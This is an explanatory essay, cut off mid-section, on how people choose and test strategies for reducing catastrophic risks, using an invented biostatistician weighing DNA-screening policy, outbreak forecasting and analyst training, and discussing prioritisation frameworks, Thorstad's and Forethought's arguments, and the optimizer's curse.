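# How individuals choose, revise and sustain strategies for reducing catastrophic risks

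## The decision and the terms needed to discuss it

People who want to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe have to decide which danger to work on, how to work on it, and how soon the work must produce results. The dangers include pandemics, nuclear war and the misuse of new technologies such as AI. Researchers choose which questions to study, officials choose which rules and programmes to push for within government, campaigners choose what to demand and from whom, and donors choose whom to fund. Someone changing career may have to choose among these roles, often with limited savings and little idea of how good they would be at any of them.

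People can know a lot about a risk and still not know what they should do about it. BlueDot Impact, a London organisation that trains people for AI safety work, runs a free project called *Personal Theory of Impact* for people in this position who have already taken a course on the subject. Participants spend at least 20 hours over two weeks reading, talking to people in the field and trying out small pieces of the work. They then write one or two pages on what they would spend six months doing full-time, and why. Six months is a sensible period to plan for because a wrong choice would have consequences, but most people could recover from them.

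### Terms

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. For example, a pandemic that killed several hundred million people would be a catastrophe even if most governments survived. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, for example from an engineered pandemic with no survivors, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Every existential risk is also a catastrophic risk, but most catastrophes would not be existential.

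In December 2022 Congress defined "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" in Title 6 (*Domestic Security*) of the U.S. Code. The first definition covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", which is close to the usage here. The second is narrower than the usage here and covers only human extinction. Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction alone is too narrow. Her counterexamples include a nuclear war that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence level, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and a change in climate that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

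Greaves also notes that people disagree about how bad extinction would be. If the goodness of the world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, early extinction is an enormous loss. People who care mainly about effects on particular people, or who put relief of suffering far ahead of happiness, may not reach that verdict, though they can still regard permanent tyranny as a catastrophe. A donor who counts only extinction as a catastrophe has much less reason to fund work against permanent dictatorship.

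The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 90% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of 100 lives.

Marginal impact is what one more unit of work or money adds to what is already there. For example, the eleventh analyst on a team usually adds less than the first. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. If the runner-up for a job would have done it 90% as well as the person hired, the employer gains only the remaining 10% by hiring that person instead.

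Sentinel Bio is a non-profit that works on biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous biological accidents and attacks. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, three of its staff, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), write that their strategy requires somebody to secure benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, and that as far as they can tell nobody works on this full-time. A competent person who took up the problem would be the first to work on it full-time and would probably not displace anyone, but this does not show whether they could succeed.

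A theory of change is a stated chain of causes from a person's work to the outcome wanted, with the assumptions at each step. For example: an adviser drafts a rule, the legislature passes it, DNA suppliers start refusing dangerous orders, and a would-be attacker cannot get the material, assuming that no supplier outside the rule will sell it instead. (A later section gives a procedure for writing one.)

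### Four features that make the decision hard

An existential catastrophe can happen at most once, so people trying to prevent one cannot learn by trial and error. Charities that hand out bed nets work on a problem that kills people every year, so researchers can compare deaths with and without nets, and the evaluator GiveWell could estimate in 2021 that about $5,000 spent on nets saves a life. Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential risks* makes a similar point that wars, droughts and epidemics have struck many times, and that trial and error shaped people's attitudes to them. Less severe pandemics do recur, but the worst of these are rare enough that a whole career may contain one or none, so people who work on them have to learn from smaller outbreaks, near misses and models.

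Successful prevention is also hard to recognise, because a rare catastrophe would probably not have happened over a short period anyway. Suppose a catastrophe has a constant 1% chance of striking each year if nobody tries to prevent it. The chance of ten years without one is 0.99^10, or about 90%. Now suppose a prevention programme ran for ten years without a catastrophe, and an observer began with even odds on whether it was perfect or useless. A perfect programme makes a quiet decade certain, so the quiet decade is only about 1.1 times as likely with a perfect programme as with a useless one. The observer's confidence that the programme worked should therefore rise from 50% to roughly 52.5%. If the alternative to "useless" was a programme that halved the yearly risk, which is a more realistic hope, it should rise to about 51%.

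Waiting longer helps little, because on the same assumptions the observer would need nearly 300 quiet years to become 95% confident that the programme was perfect. It would take that long because the yearly probability of a catastrophe is so low. If it had been 20%, ten quiet years would have been only 11% likely without prevention, and the same observer could reasonably have become about 90% confident. People who work on rare catastrophes therefore have to judge themselves by something other than the absence of the catastrophe.

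One person's share of any success is tiny. If a thousand people worked for ten years and together cut the probability of some catastrophe from 10% to 9% (these figures are invented), that would be a remarkable achievement. The average share would be 10 parts per million (ppm), where 1 ppm is a change of one millionth in the probability of the catastrophe. Nobody could detect a change that small, but if the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, it would save 1,000 lives in expectation.

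Some philosophers make far larger claims for small changes in probability. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) argues that what matters most is doing what is best for the course of the far future. He reasons that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, so the expected value of the future is astronomically great, and that some available actions would shift its course by more than a negligible amount. Bostrom (2013) calculates that if the Earth could support 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives in expectation.

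Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replies that this "small" reduction is not small. He distinguishes the risk in one period, *r*<sub>P</sub>, from the cumulative risk over *N* periods, *r*<sub>C</sub>:

*r*<sub>C</sub> = 1 − (1 − *r*<sub>P</sub>)<sup>*N*</sup>

Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives exist only if humanity lasts another billion years, or ten million centuries. Humanity has even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long only if existential risk falls below about two in a million per century. Many writers who stress existential risk put this century's figure at 15 to 20%. People would have to cut the risk about a hundred-thousandfold and keep it there through centuries that nobody alive today can do much about.

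Thorstad adds that preventing one catastrophe leaves the others in place. He reworks Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's model of a $250 billion programme that lowers biological risk by 1% of its starting level. On their most favourable inputs, the programme costs 12.5 cents per year of life saved. When Thorstad assumes a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. That is still below his benchmark of about $100 for good global health charities, but on the less favourable inputs the cost ranges from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

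These objections are strong against arguments that rely on the value of a vast future. They are weaker against the invented figure of 1,000 lives above, which counts only people who would die in the catastrophe itself. Thorstad also largely sets aside the hypothesis that risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a low level. If true, that hypothesis would restore much of the value he removes. Beckstead concedes that the simplest assumptions supporting his thesis also imply that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finite one, and he says he has no solution. People who multiply small probabilities by large stakes should probably trust the result less as the probabilities shrink and the stakes grow.

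The last difficulty is that the deadline is unknown, because nobody can say when a catastrophe would come or how long a given safeguard will keep working. In June 2026, Sentinel Bio published a strategy for DNA security with targets for 2030, a date picked for planning that could fall before or after the real deadline. One target was for more than 80% of companies providing synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to check both orders and customers. By November, Monrad and colleagues were reporting that new ways of assembling genomes from short fragments had made checks on gene-length orders insufficient on their own, and that AI agents might defeat many current checks unless somebody patched them. They are keeping to the strategy and extending it to shorter fragments, but say they would give lower priority to interventions they have long championed if the technology or the politics changed enough.

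### Mara and her three options

Most of the worked examples from here on concern Mara, an invented 30-year-old biostatistician with enough savings to live for a year without pay. She worries about pandemics, both natural and deliberate, and has three options. Any probabilities or sums in her examples are also invented and serve only to show the method.

Option A is to help draft and pass a rule requiring DNA-synthesis firms to screen their orders. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how screening works. When a customer orders a custom sequence, the supplier compares it with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily, but a single supplier that doesn't can give anyone a way around screening.

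Work on nucleic acid screening is well advanced in the United States. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this work to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and describes what followed as a progression of reactive steps by government and private bodies. The latest step came on 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a national policy 15 months after its deadline. According to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's commentary *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic nucleic acids from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code). The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It leaves out privately funded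 laboratories, companies and individuals, and a later administration can revise it. Bills in both chambers of Congress could close the gap, but as of mid-November neither had become law.

Mara would be one of many supporters of mandatory DNA-synthesis screening. Senator Cotton's office lists several makers of synthetic DNA among the endorsers of his bill. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announces an open letter for compulsory screening whose signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The bill may well pass without her, in which case her counterfactual impact on its passage would be close to zero however hard she worked. She might have more impact where fewer people are working, for instance on benchtop machines or on rules abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins,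 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. According to ChinaTalk, China has about 34% of the world's DNA-synthesis providers.

Option B is to build outbreak-forecasting capacity in a health ministry. It uses the training Mara already has, and it would help against natural outbreaks as well as deliberate ones. She can also learn from the work by comparing forecasts of seasonal influenza with what happened each winter. But a forecast saves nobody unless officials act on it, and a model that does well on influenza may do badly on a new pathogen.

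Option C is to found a training programme for biosecurity analysts, which would begin to produce benefits after five years. If it worked, a dozen or more people might be doing what Mara would otherwise do alone. But her savings last one year, so she would have to find money long before she had results to show. Her graduates would also need jobs, and they would be of little use against a catastrophe in year three.

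### The order of the decisions

Mara first has to decide which risk to work on by comparing how large each problem is, how neglected it is and how far additional work would reduce it. Those comparisons rest on guesses, so she checks whether different guesses would change the ranking. Next she writes a theory of change for each option, chooses between options that depend on a few causal paths and options that spread over many, and decides by when the work has to produce results. Then she asks which of the remaining options suits her, given what other people are already doing. Once she has started, she has to judge whether the work is making progress, decide what to do after a failure, and find a way to keep going for years.

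The order saves effort, because there is little point in polishing a plan against the wrong risk, but she may have to return to earlier questions. If she writes out the theory of change for option A and finds a step that nobody knows how to take, her estimate of how much additional work would reduce that risk was too high, and the ranking that relied on it may change. If she decides that the work must produce results within three years, option C drops out. If she then finds that she is a poor lobbyist, she could fall back on option B or look for a different role in option A's theory of change. Under the new policy, a federal standards agency will test screening systems and suppliers with realistic attempts to get past them. Somebody has to design those tests and analyse the results, and as a biostatistician she might be much better at that than at lobbying.

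## Choosing which risk to work on

People who compare global problems usually ask how much the world would gain from solving each one (scale), how much money and labour it already gets (neglectedness), and how much difference more of either would make (tractability). In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours traces this framework to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that began inside GiveWell and was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. 80,000 Hours then developed it with staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

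Tractability was the hardest of these to define. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, gave the term a mathematical meaning by deriving a formula for the expected benefit of a dollar of research. By early 2017, 80,000 Hours had replaced its qualitative scores with a similar definition, which it explained in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. It defined tractability as the share of the problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it.

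### Deriving the framework

Let *S* be the value of solving the whole problem, *R* the resources that people already spend on it, and *p* the expected share of the problem that those resources solve. One more dollar is then worth *S* × d*p*/d*R*. Nobody can look up d*p*/d*R*, so the framework splits it into parts that are easier to guess:

d*p*/d*R* = (*R* × d*p*/d*R*) × (1/*R*)

The bracketed term *R* × d*p*/d*R* is tractability, the share of the problem solved per proportional increase in resources, and 1/*R* is neglectedness. The product of scale, tractability and neglectedness is the value of the extra dollar.

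The simplest assumption about *p* is that returns are logarithmic, *p* = *a* + *k* ln *R*. Every doubling of resources then solves the same share of the problem, *k* × ln 2, or about 0.69*k*, and an extra dollar solves *k*/*R*.

Take two invented problems whose catastrophes would be equally bad. Problem P carries a 3% risk of catastrophe and gets $1 billion a year, and doubling the spending would remove 10% of the risk. Problem Q carries a 10% risk and gets $5 billion, and doubling the spending would remove 2% of the risk. An extra $1 million buys:

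- on P, 0.03 × (0.10 / 0.69) × (1 / 1,000) ≈ 4.3 ppm
- on Q, 0.10 × (0.02 / 0.69) × (1 / 5,000) ≈ 0.58 ppm

P is about 7.5 times better because it is five times as neglected and five times as tractable, although Q is more than three times as large. Dividing by 0.69 changes the absolute figures but not the ratio. Taking a thousandth of the effect of a doubling would give P only 3 ppm, which is too low because the first million dollars of a doubling buy more than the last.

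80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points mean a tenfold difference, so that people can add scores instead of multiplying estimates. It is reasonably confident in a gap of four points, a hundredfold difference, and treats a gap of three or less as a close call. P leads Q by less than two points, so the example is a close call by that standard, even though a 7.5-fold difference seems decisive. In real cases, every input is also a guess.

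Logarithmic returns are also an assumption, but there are reasons to make it. Suppose nobody knows whether a vaccine will cost $10 million or $10 billion to develop, and success seems equally likely to come at each doubling in between. Then each doubling of the budget adds the same chance of getting a vaccine. Cotton-Barratt argues that returns should also be roughly logarithmic in fields made up of many different one-off problems, because people take the best and cheapest opportunities first. He notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly over time while the resources spent on them have grown exponentially, as we would expect if returns were logarithmic. He expects the rule to fail at the very start of a field, when returns may be higher, and towards the end, when they may be lower.

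According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Coefficient Giving assumes logarithmic returns by default, but in 2021 it modelled GiveWell's spending with a curve on which returns fall more slowly. Ten times the funding makes the next dollar worth a tenth as much on a logarithmic curve, but about 40% as much on the GiveWell curve. Someone who assumes that ten times the funding always means a tenth of the impact per extra dollar could therefore underestimate that impact by a factor of four.

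### Where the framework misleads

For some problems, extra money achieves little until total funding reaches a threshold. A commenter on *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gave the example of a drug that costs $1 billion to create. If donors have pledged $10 million, doubling that amount covers another 1% of the cost, and if they have pledged $100 million, doubling it covers another 10%. The drug looks ten times as tractable in the second case but a tenth as neglected, so the two cases score the same. But the drug helps no one until it is fully funded. If donors have pledged $990 million, the last $10 million is worth as much as the drug itself, and if they have pledged almost nothing, the next $10 million may be worth nothing.

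Laws have thresholds too. In Mara's option A, a DNA-screening bill already has many supporters. That could be a reason to join them if the bill is a few votes short, but it also makes the bill more likely to pass without her. Thresholds matter less when nobody knows where they are, because each extra dollar or vote then has some chance of being the one that reaches the threshold. 80,000 Hours thinks diminishing returns are normal for broad problems, but says returns may increase inside an organisation or while very few people work on an issue.

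It is also easy to count neglectedness twice. Many people judge a problem tractable because nobody has done the easiest work yet, then give it further credit for being neglected. This would happen with P and Q if someone defined tractability as the share of the problem that $1 million solves. That share is 25 times larger for P, partly because P's budget is smaller. Multiplying by neglectedness as well would make P look 37.5 times better than Q instead of 7.5.

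How people define a problem can distort comparisons just as much. Sentinel Bio knows of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop DNA synthesisers. Defined that narrowly, the problem looks almost completely neglected, but its scale must then include only the part of the risk that involves benchtop machines. A comparison that pairs the tiny budget with the whole risk of engineered pandemics is worthless. Indirect effort also makes it harder to judge how neglected a problem is. Few institutes study how to prevent ageing, but much other biomedical research bears on it. 80,000 Hours counts only the direct effort, and lowers its estimate of tractability to allow for the promising ideas that other researchers have already tried.

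The framework has no separate term for urgency, which should be counted under neglectedness. In *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, 80,000 Hours notes that a malaria net lasts about two years, so the relevant spending on nets is what donors spend within two years. A vaccine needs inventing only once, so the relevant spending is the total over the whole history of the research. Someone working on a one-off solution should therefore count the money that others will spend before the danger arrives. Suppose P needs a one-off solution and others will spend $20 billion on it in time. If doubling that total would still remove 10% of the risk, an extra $1 million buys only 0.22 ppm of risk reduction, and Q is ahead. When a problem is urgent, later money will come too late to be counted. This already makes the problem more neglected, so a separate bonus for urgency would count it twice.

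If one person doesn't do a piece of work, somebody else often does it later. In such cases, doing the work now only brings the result sooner. That is worth a great deal if the catastrophe might happen before the other person would have finished, and very little if it could only happen decades afterwards.

### Estimating cost-effectiveness directly

People fund or join particular projects rather than whole problems such as pandemics, and projects within one problem can differ more in value than the averages of two problems do. All three of Mara's options concern pandemics, so she cannot choose among them by the scale, neglectedness and tractability of pandemics as a whole.

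She could instead estimate a project's d*p*/d*R* without splitting it. Suppose she believes that a $1 million campaign would raise the chance of a screening law by one percentage point, and that the law would remove 5% of a 1% risk of an engineered pandemic. The campaign would then reduce the risk by an expected 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 ppm. She wouldn't need to know how much the world spends on biosecurity or whether returns to that spending diminish. The number of other campaigners would matter only because it affects her estimate of how much the campaign raises the law's chances.

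This is a strong argument for skipping the framework whenever a direct estimate is possible. Someone who knows all three factors already knows the cost-effectiveness, since it is their product, and adding up total spending on a problem takes extra work and can introduce errors. 80,000 Hours agrees that comparing the cost-effectiveness of past projects is sensible where the data exist, as they do for much of global health. It says the method is extremely hard to use for political advocacy, original research, and fields with no well-studied interventions, which together make up most work on catastrophic risks.

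People may also find the factors easier to guess than their product. Few could say what share of the nuclear problem a further $1,000 would solve, but many could say roughly how much governments and foundations spend on it, and whether doubling that would solve closer to 1% or 10% of the problem. The framework works best for drawing up a shortlist of problems. When choosing between projects on the shortlisted problems, it is worth trying a direct estimate, even a crude one.

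### How much is at stake

The badness of the catastrophe cancelled out in the comparison of P and Q, but it doesn't when one danger would kill many people and another would kill everyone. For example, one danger might be a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people, and the other a 0.1% chance of extinction. Both figures are invented, and the table below ignores any lasting effects of the pandemic on later generations.

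| What humanity would lose by dying out | Expected lives lost, 10% chance of 100 million deaths | Expected lives lost, 0.1% chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 8 billion people alive today | 10 million | 8 million |
| Those 8 billion and 30 billion born later | 10 million | 38 million |
| 10 billion lives a century, with a 20% risk of extinction in every century | 10 million | 50 million |
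| Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives | 10 million | 10 trillion |

In the last row, extinction matters a million times more than the pandemic, and no plausible difference in neglectedness or tractability could outweigh that. In the other rows, such differences could easily determine which risk is better to work on.

Thorstad makes three criticisms of people who reason from the last row. The previous section covered his point about cumulative risk, that the future lives Bostrom counts will exist only if risk stays tiny for ten million centuries. Thorstad adds that generations would find it very hard to coordinate to keep risk that low. If the present generation runs a one-in-ten risk and the target is an average of one in a million, at least 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to compensate, and nobody alive today could make them do so.

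He also objects that such calculations ignore background risk, the other dangers that would remain after people had dealt with one. Thorstad (2022) explains this in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, using a model from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the model, every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction and has value *v* if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. That is four centuries' worth of value at a 20% risk, and nearly a thousand at 0.1%.

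Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*, and surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and the expected future after it. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. It doesn't depend on the level of risk, because a higher risk means a bigger reduction but a shorter future to save, and these effects cancel exactly. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth the same as halving it from 2% to 1%, and neither can be worth more than one century of human life. If *f* is instead the reduction in percentage points, the gain is *fv*/*r*, so the same reduction is worth a hundred times less when the risk is 20% than when it is 0.2%.

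This is awkward for anyone who argues that reducing existential risk is astronomically important because the risk is very high. It remains so when Thorstad relaxes the assumptions. If the value of each century grows linearly, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half the value of the present century. If the cut instead applies to every future century, it is worth five-ninths of the present century's value.

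He applies the same reasoning to the $250 billion biosecurity programme from the previous section. If the programme lowers biological risk only in this century, which seems more realistic, a year of life costs $250 instead of $50 on the most favourable inputs, with total risk at 20% per century. With a lower estimate of biological risk from the same set of inputs, a year of life costs $1,000 if total risk is 20% and $50 if it is 1%. His benchmark for a good health charity is about $100, so whether the programme beats one can depend on the size of the other risks.

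Thorstad's remaining objection is that writers assume the future population will be about as large as the available space can support. Demographers expect the world's population to stop growing by 2100 and then shrink, and for decades most rich countries have had too few births to replace their populations. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no catastrophes. The second row of the table uses the top of that range. William MacAskill's figure for a long future on Earth is 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> people, more than a million times larger.

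Thorstad finds a similar effect in a model by Christian Tarsney, in which humanity spreads through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, spending on survival beats spending on present needs as long as the extinction risk is below 1.34% per century. If settlers take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on, the risk has to be below about 0.145%. Thorstad also cites work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden suggesting that, if populations are going to shrink anyway, wars and famines in the coming decades could change the number of future people a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would. If so, people should give much more weight to catastrophes that humanity would survive.

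These criticisms make the last row of the table hard to rely on, but they don't show that work on catastrophes is a poor use of money. Thorstad's biosecurity model leaves out the benefit of preventing pandemics that stop short of extinction, the only kind people have seen. Including that benefit would make the programme look better.

### The time of perils

The usual reply to Thorstad is that risk won't stay constant. Carl Sagan, and later Ord, argued that humanity is passing through a time of perils, in which it has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. On this view, if humanity survives this period, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there.

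Thorstad estimates how much value this would restore by returning to the example of a 10% cut in a 20% risk this century. If the perils last two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01% per century, the cut is worth 160 centuries of human life rather than a tenth of one. On those assumptions, the 0.1% extinction risk in the table would mean the loss of about 80 billion expected lives. But the result is very sensitive to both assumptions. The value falls to 27 centuries if the perils last ten centuries, and to a tenth of a century if they last fifty. If they last two centuries but the later risk is 1% per century, the value is 1.6 centuries. The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is extremely low, and Thorstad doubts the arguments for expecting both.

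Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds that their account lacks detail and asks what particular improvements could achieve. For example, if greater unity led a state with 5% of the world's people to care about everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect and might take existential risk up to twenty times more seriously. But lowering the risk from 20% to 0.01% requires a two-thousandfold reduction.

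Leopold Aschenbrenner makes an economic argument that Thorstad thinks is probably the best available. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a rational society moves workers and research into safety, and risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect one towards it. Societies also can't be relied on to spend the best amount on safety, because each country would like the others to pay and elections reward quick results.

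Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, with most of it coming from engineered pandemics and AI. He puts all natural risks together at one in ten thousand. Settling other planets, which some people hope will make humanity safe, would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these natural risks make up very little of his total.

Thorstad mentions only in a footnote the argument that AI could end the perils by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks, and he sets it aside as too difficult to treat in one paper. That is a large gap, because he gives readers who find the argument plausible no reason to reject the time of perils. Also, somebody who gives the two-century version only a 1% chance, and otherwise expects constant risk, should still value that 10% cut at about 1.7 centuries, or 17 times what the constant-risk model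 gives. To bring the value down to what that model gives, Thorstad would need to show that the hypothesis is extremely improbable, and he shows only that it is doubtful. But nearly all of the 1.7 centuries come from a scenario whose 1% probability is made up, so few people should choose a career on the basis of that estimate.

### Surviving and flourishing

Someone can accept that the long-run future matters most without concluding that preventing catastrophe comes first. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) models the expected value of the future as roughly *S* × *F*. *S* (Surviving) is the probability of getting through this century without losing nearly all of the future's value, and *F* (Flourishing) is how good the future would be if humanity does get through, as a share of the best feasible future.

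Forethought, a research group, illustrates this with *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%. Raising *S* by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.001. Raising *F* by one point adds 0.01 × 0.80, or 0.008, which is eight times as much. The ratio is larger for closing 1% of the gap to 100%, which adds 0.0002 for *S* and 0.0072 for *F*, or 36 times as much. Work on *F* might mean deciding which values to build into AI systems, who may claim resources in space, or how to prevent a military coup carried out with AI.

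Forethought also considers what kind of world is likely to be saved when someone prevents a catastrophe. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1% and a 38% risk. The expected *F* is 10%. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world was the badly run one, and the expected *F* falls to 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is then worth about a fifth of what the 10% figure suggested.

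Forethought estimates that Flourishing is about 100 times larger in scale than Surviving and 10 to 100 times more neglected, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. It concludes that the two are of at least comparable priority. Its estimates of the difference in scale range from about 2 times to nearly 10,000 times, mostly because *F* could be anything from 1% to 50%. Someone who thinks a peaceful, happy and free society would already be close to the best possible might put *F* at 80%. If *S* were also 80%, raising either by a percentage point would be worth the same.

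Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. In its example, governments could remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, but that government's authoritarian habits would make the future 5% worse for ever. If surviving without a world government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 99 without one and 95 with one. An altruist following Bostrom's rule would still favour forming it, because doing so removes the risk of extinction.

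The rule would be safe if nearly every possible future were either excellent or close to worthless, because then only the chance of catastrophe would matter. Forethought considers several reasons for believing this and rejects them:

- Perhaps any decent civilisation drifts towards the best one over time. But a dictator who never died might learn what was good and not care.
- Perhaps value has a ceiling that most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. But suffering seems to have no matching floor, and then a minute chance of a vast hell could make humanity's survival bad in expectation, which hardly supports the rule.
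- Perhaps the best uses of resources are thousands of times better than the rest, so that anything less counts for almost nothing. Forethought is undecided about this, but notes that different groups might each control part of the future. If a tenth of all resources went to the best uses, the future would be worth about a tenth of the maximum.

The most serious objections are practical, and Forethought raises several itself. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment on its own, but rules about space or the rights of AI systems need governments to agree, and some people would have selfish reasons to oppose them. The fields of AI safety and AI governance took many years to develop, and a new field that took as long might not be ready until after the important decisions about AI have been made. Forethought accepts that work on Flourishing looks comparatively better if human-level AI is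 at least three years away. But it points out that work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens also looked intractable a decade ago, and that dozens of organisations now do it.

Another objection is that the effects of anything short of a catastrophe will fade over the centuries. Forethought replies that this century may fix some values and institutions permanently, for example through a world government or a handover of power to AI. That is possible, but no known institution has lasted nearly as long as the argument requires.

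Forethought's argument is also hard to combine with Thorstad's. Forethought leaves out benefits before 2100 because it assumes that the long-run future outweighs them. If Thorstad is right that the future is probably short or thinly populated, much of the value of preventing a catastrophe lies in saving people who are alive now, and most work on Flourishing would do little for them. Mara cares mainly about those people, so she has good reason to stay with pandemics, and to count those that would kill millions as well as those that would kill everybody.

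## Testing a ranking that rests on guesses

The estimates behind a ranking can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Random errors make some options look too good and others too bad. These errors can do harm because people act on the option that comes out on top, and that option is more likely than the others to owe its place to an overestimate.

### Why the winner disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proposed a correction. Suppose ten projects are each truly worth 10 units, and somebody estimates the value of each with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 5. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the highest of the ten averages about 17.7, because the largest of ten such errors averages about 1.54 standard deviations. A funder who chooses the project with the highest estimate would therefore expect about 17.7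 units on average but get 10. With thirty projects, the highest estimate would average about 20.

People who work on rare catastrophes will probably never find out that the option they chose was worth less than they estimated, so for them "truly worth" has to mean something like the expected value somebody would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject, uses this definition.

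The curse is weaker when the projects' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the gaps equal one standard deviation of the error, people who choose the option with the highest estimate pick the best one 73% of the time, and the result falls short of the estimate by 0.54 standard deviations on average. With gaps twice as large, they pick the best option 92% of the time and the average shortfall is 0.21. The original paper gave these shortfalls as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation.

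A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse makes the top estimate too optimistic, but the decision itself may be fine. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The decision suffers when some estimates are much more uncertain than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities, half of them "grounded" and half "speculative". The true effects of both kinds had a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars, but the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for the grounded charities and 200 for the speculative ones. In ten thousand runs, a speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Considering only the grounded charities and funding the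 one with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the estimator would have guessed before studying that particular option. The adjusted value is a weighted average:

adjusted value = *α* × estimate + (1 − *α*) × prior mean

*α* = 1 / (1 + (*σ*<sub>error</sub> / *σ*<sub>true</sub>)<sup>2</sup>)

Here *σ*<sub>error</sub> is the spread of the errors and *σ*<sub>true</sub> is the spread of true values among options of that kind. Suppose the person choosing among the ten projects had expected such projects to be worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. That equals the spread of the errors, so *α* is one half, and an estimate of 18 shrinks to 14. This is still too high, because the ten projects all have the same true value. Someone who knew this would set *σ*<sub>true</sub> to zero and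 ignore the estimates.

In titotal's simulation, *α* is 0.8 for the grounded charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative charity has to look four times as good to rank equally. With this correction, the choice between the best-looking charity of each kind was right about 75% of the time, up from about 30% without it.

When errors can be as large as a factor of ten, it makes more sense to apply the formula to logarithms. Suppose Mara expects projects like hers to reduce risk by about 1 ppm, give or take a factor of three, and a calculation that could be off by a factor of ten puts one of them at 100 ppm. If she treats each of those factors as one standard deviation, the formula lowers the estimate to about 2.3 ppm. If she had expected projects to vary by a factor of ten instead of three, the formula would give 10 ppm.

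The prior therefore matters a great deal, but it is hard to say where it should come from, because nobody observes the true effects of most charities and so nobody can measure how much they vary. titotal adds that estimates often share errors, which weakens the curse, so anyone who treats the errors as independent will correct too much. Partly for such reasons, GiveWell makes no explicit correction and relies on close scrutiny of its leading options. It does discount particular weak findings, and multiplies the measured benefit of one deworming trial by 0.13. titotal suspects that this approach still favours the more uncertain charities. People comparing catastrophic risks have even less data than GiveWell, so I would not trust anyone's exact value of *α*. But the direction of the correction is clear, and an option with vague evidence should rank first only if its estimate is far higher than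 the others.

### One chain of reasoning or many weak arguments

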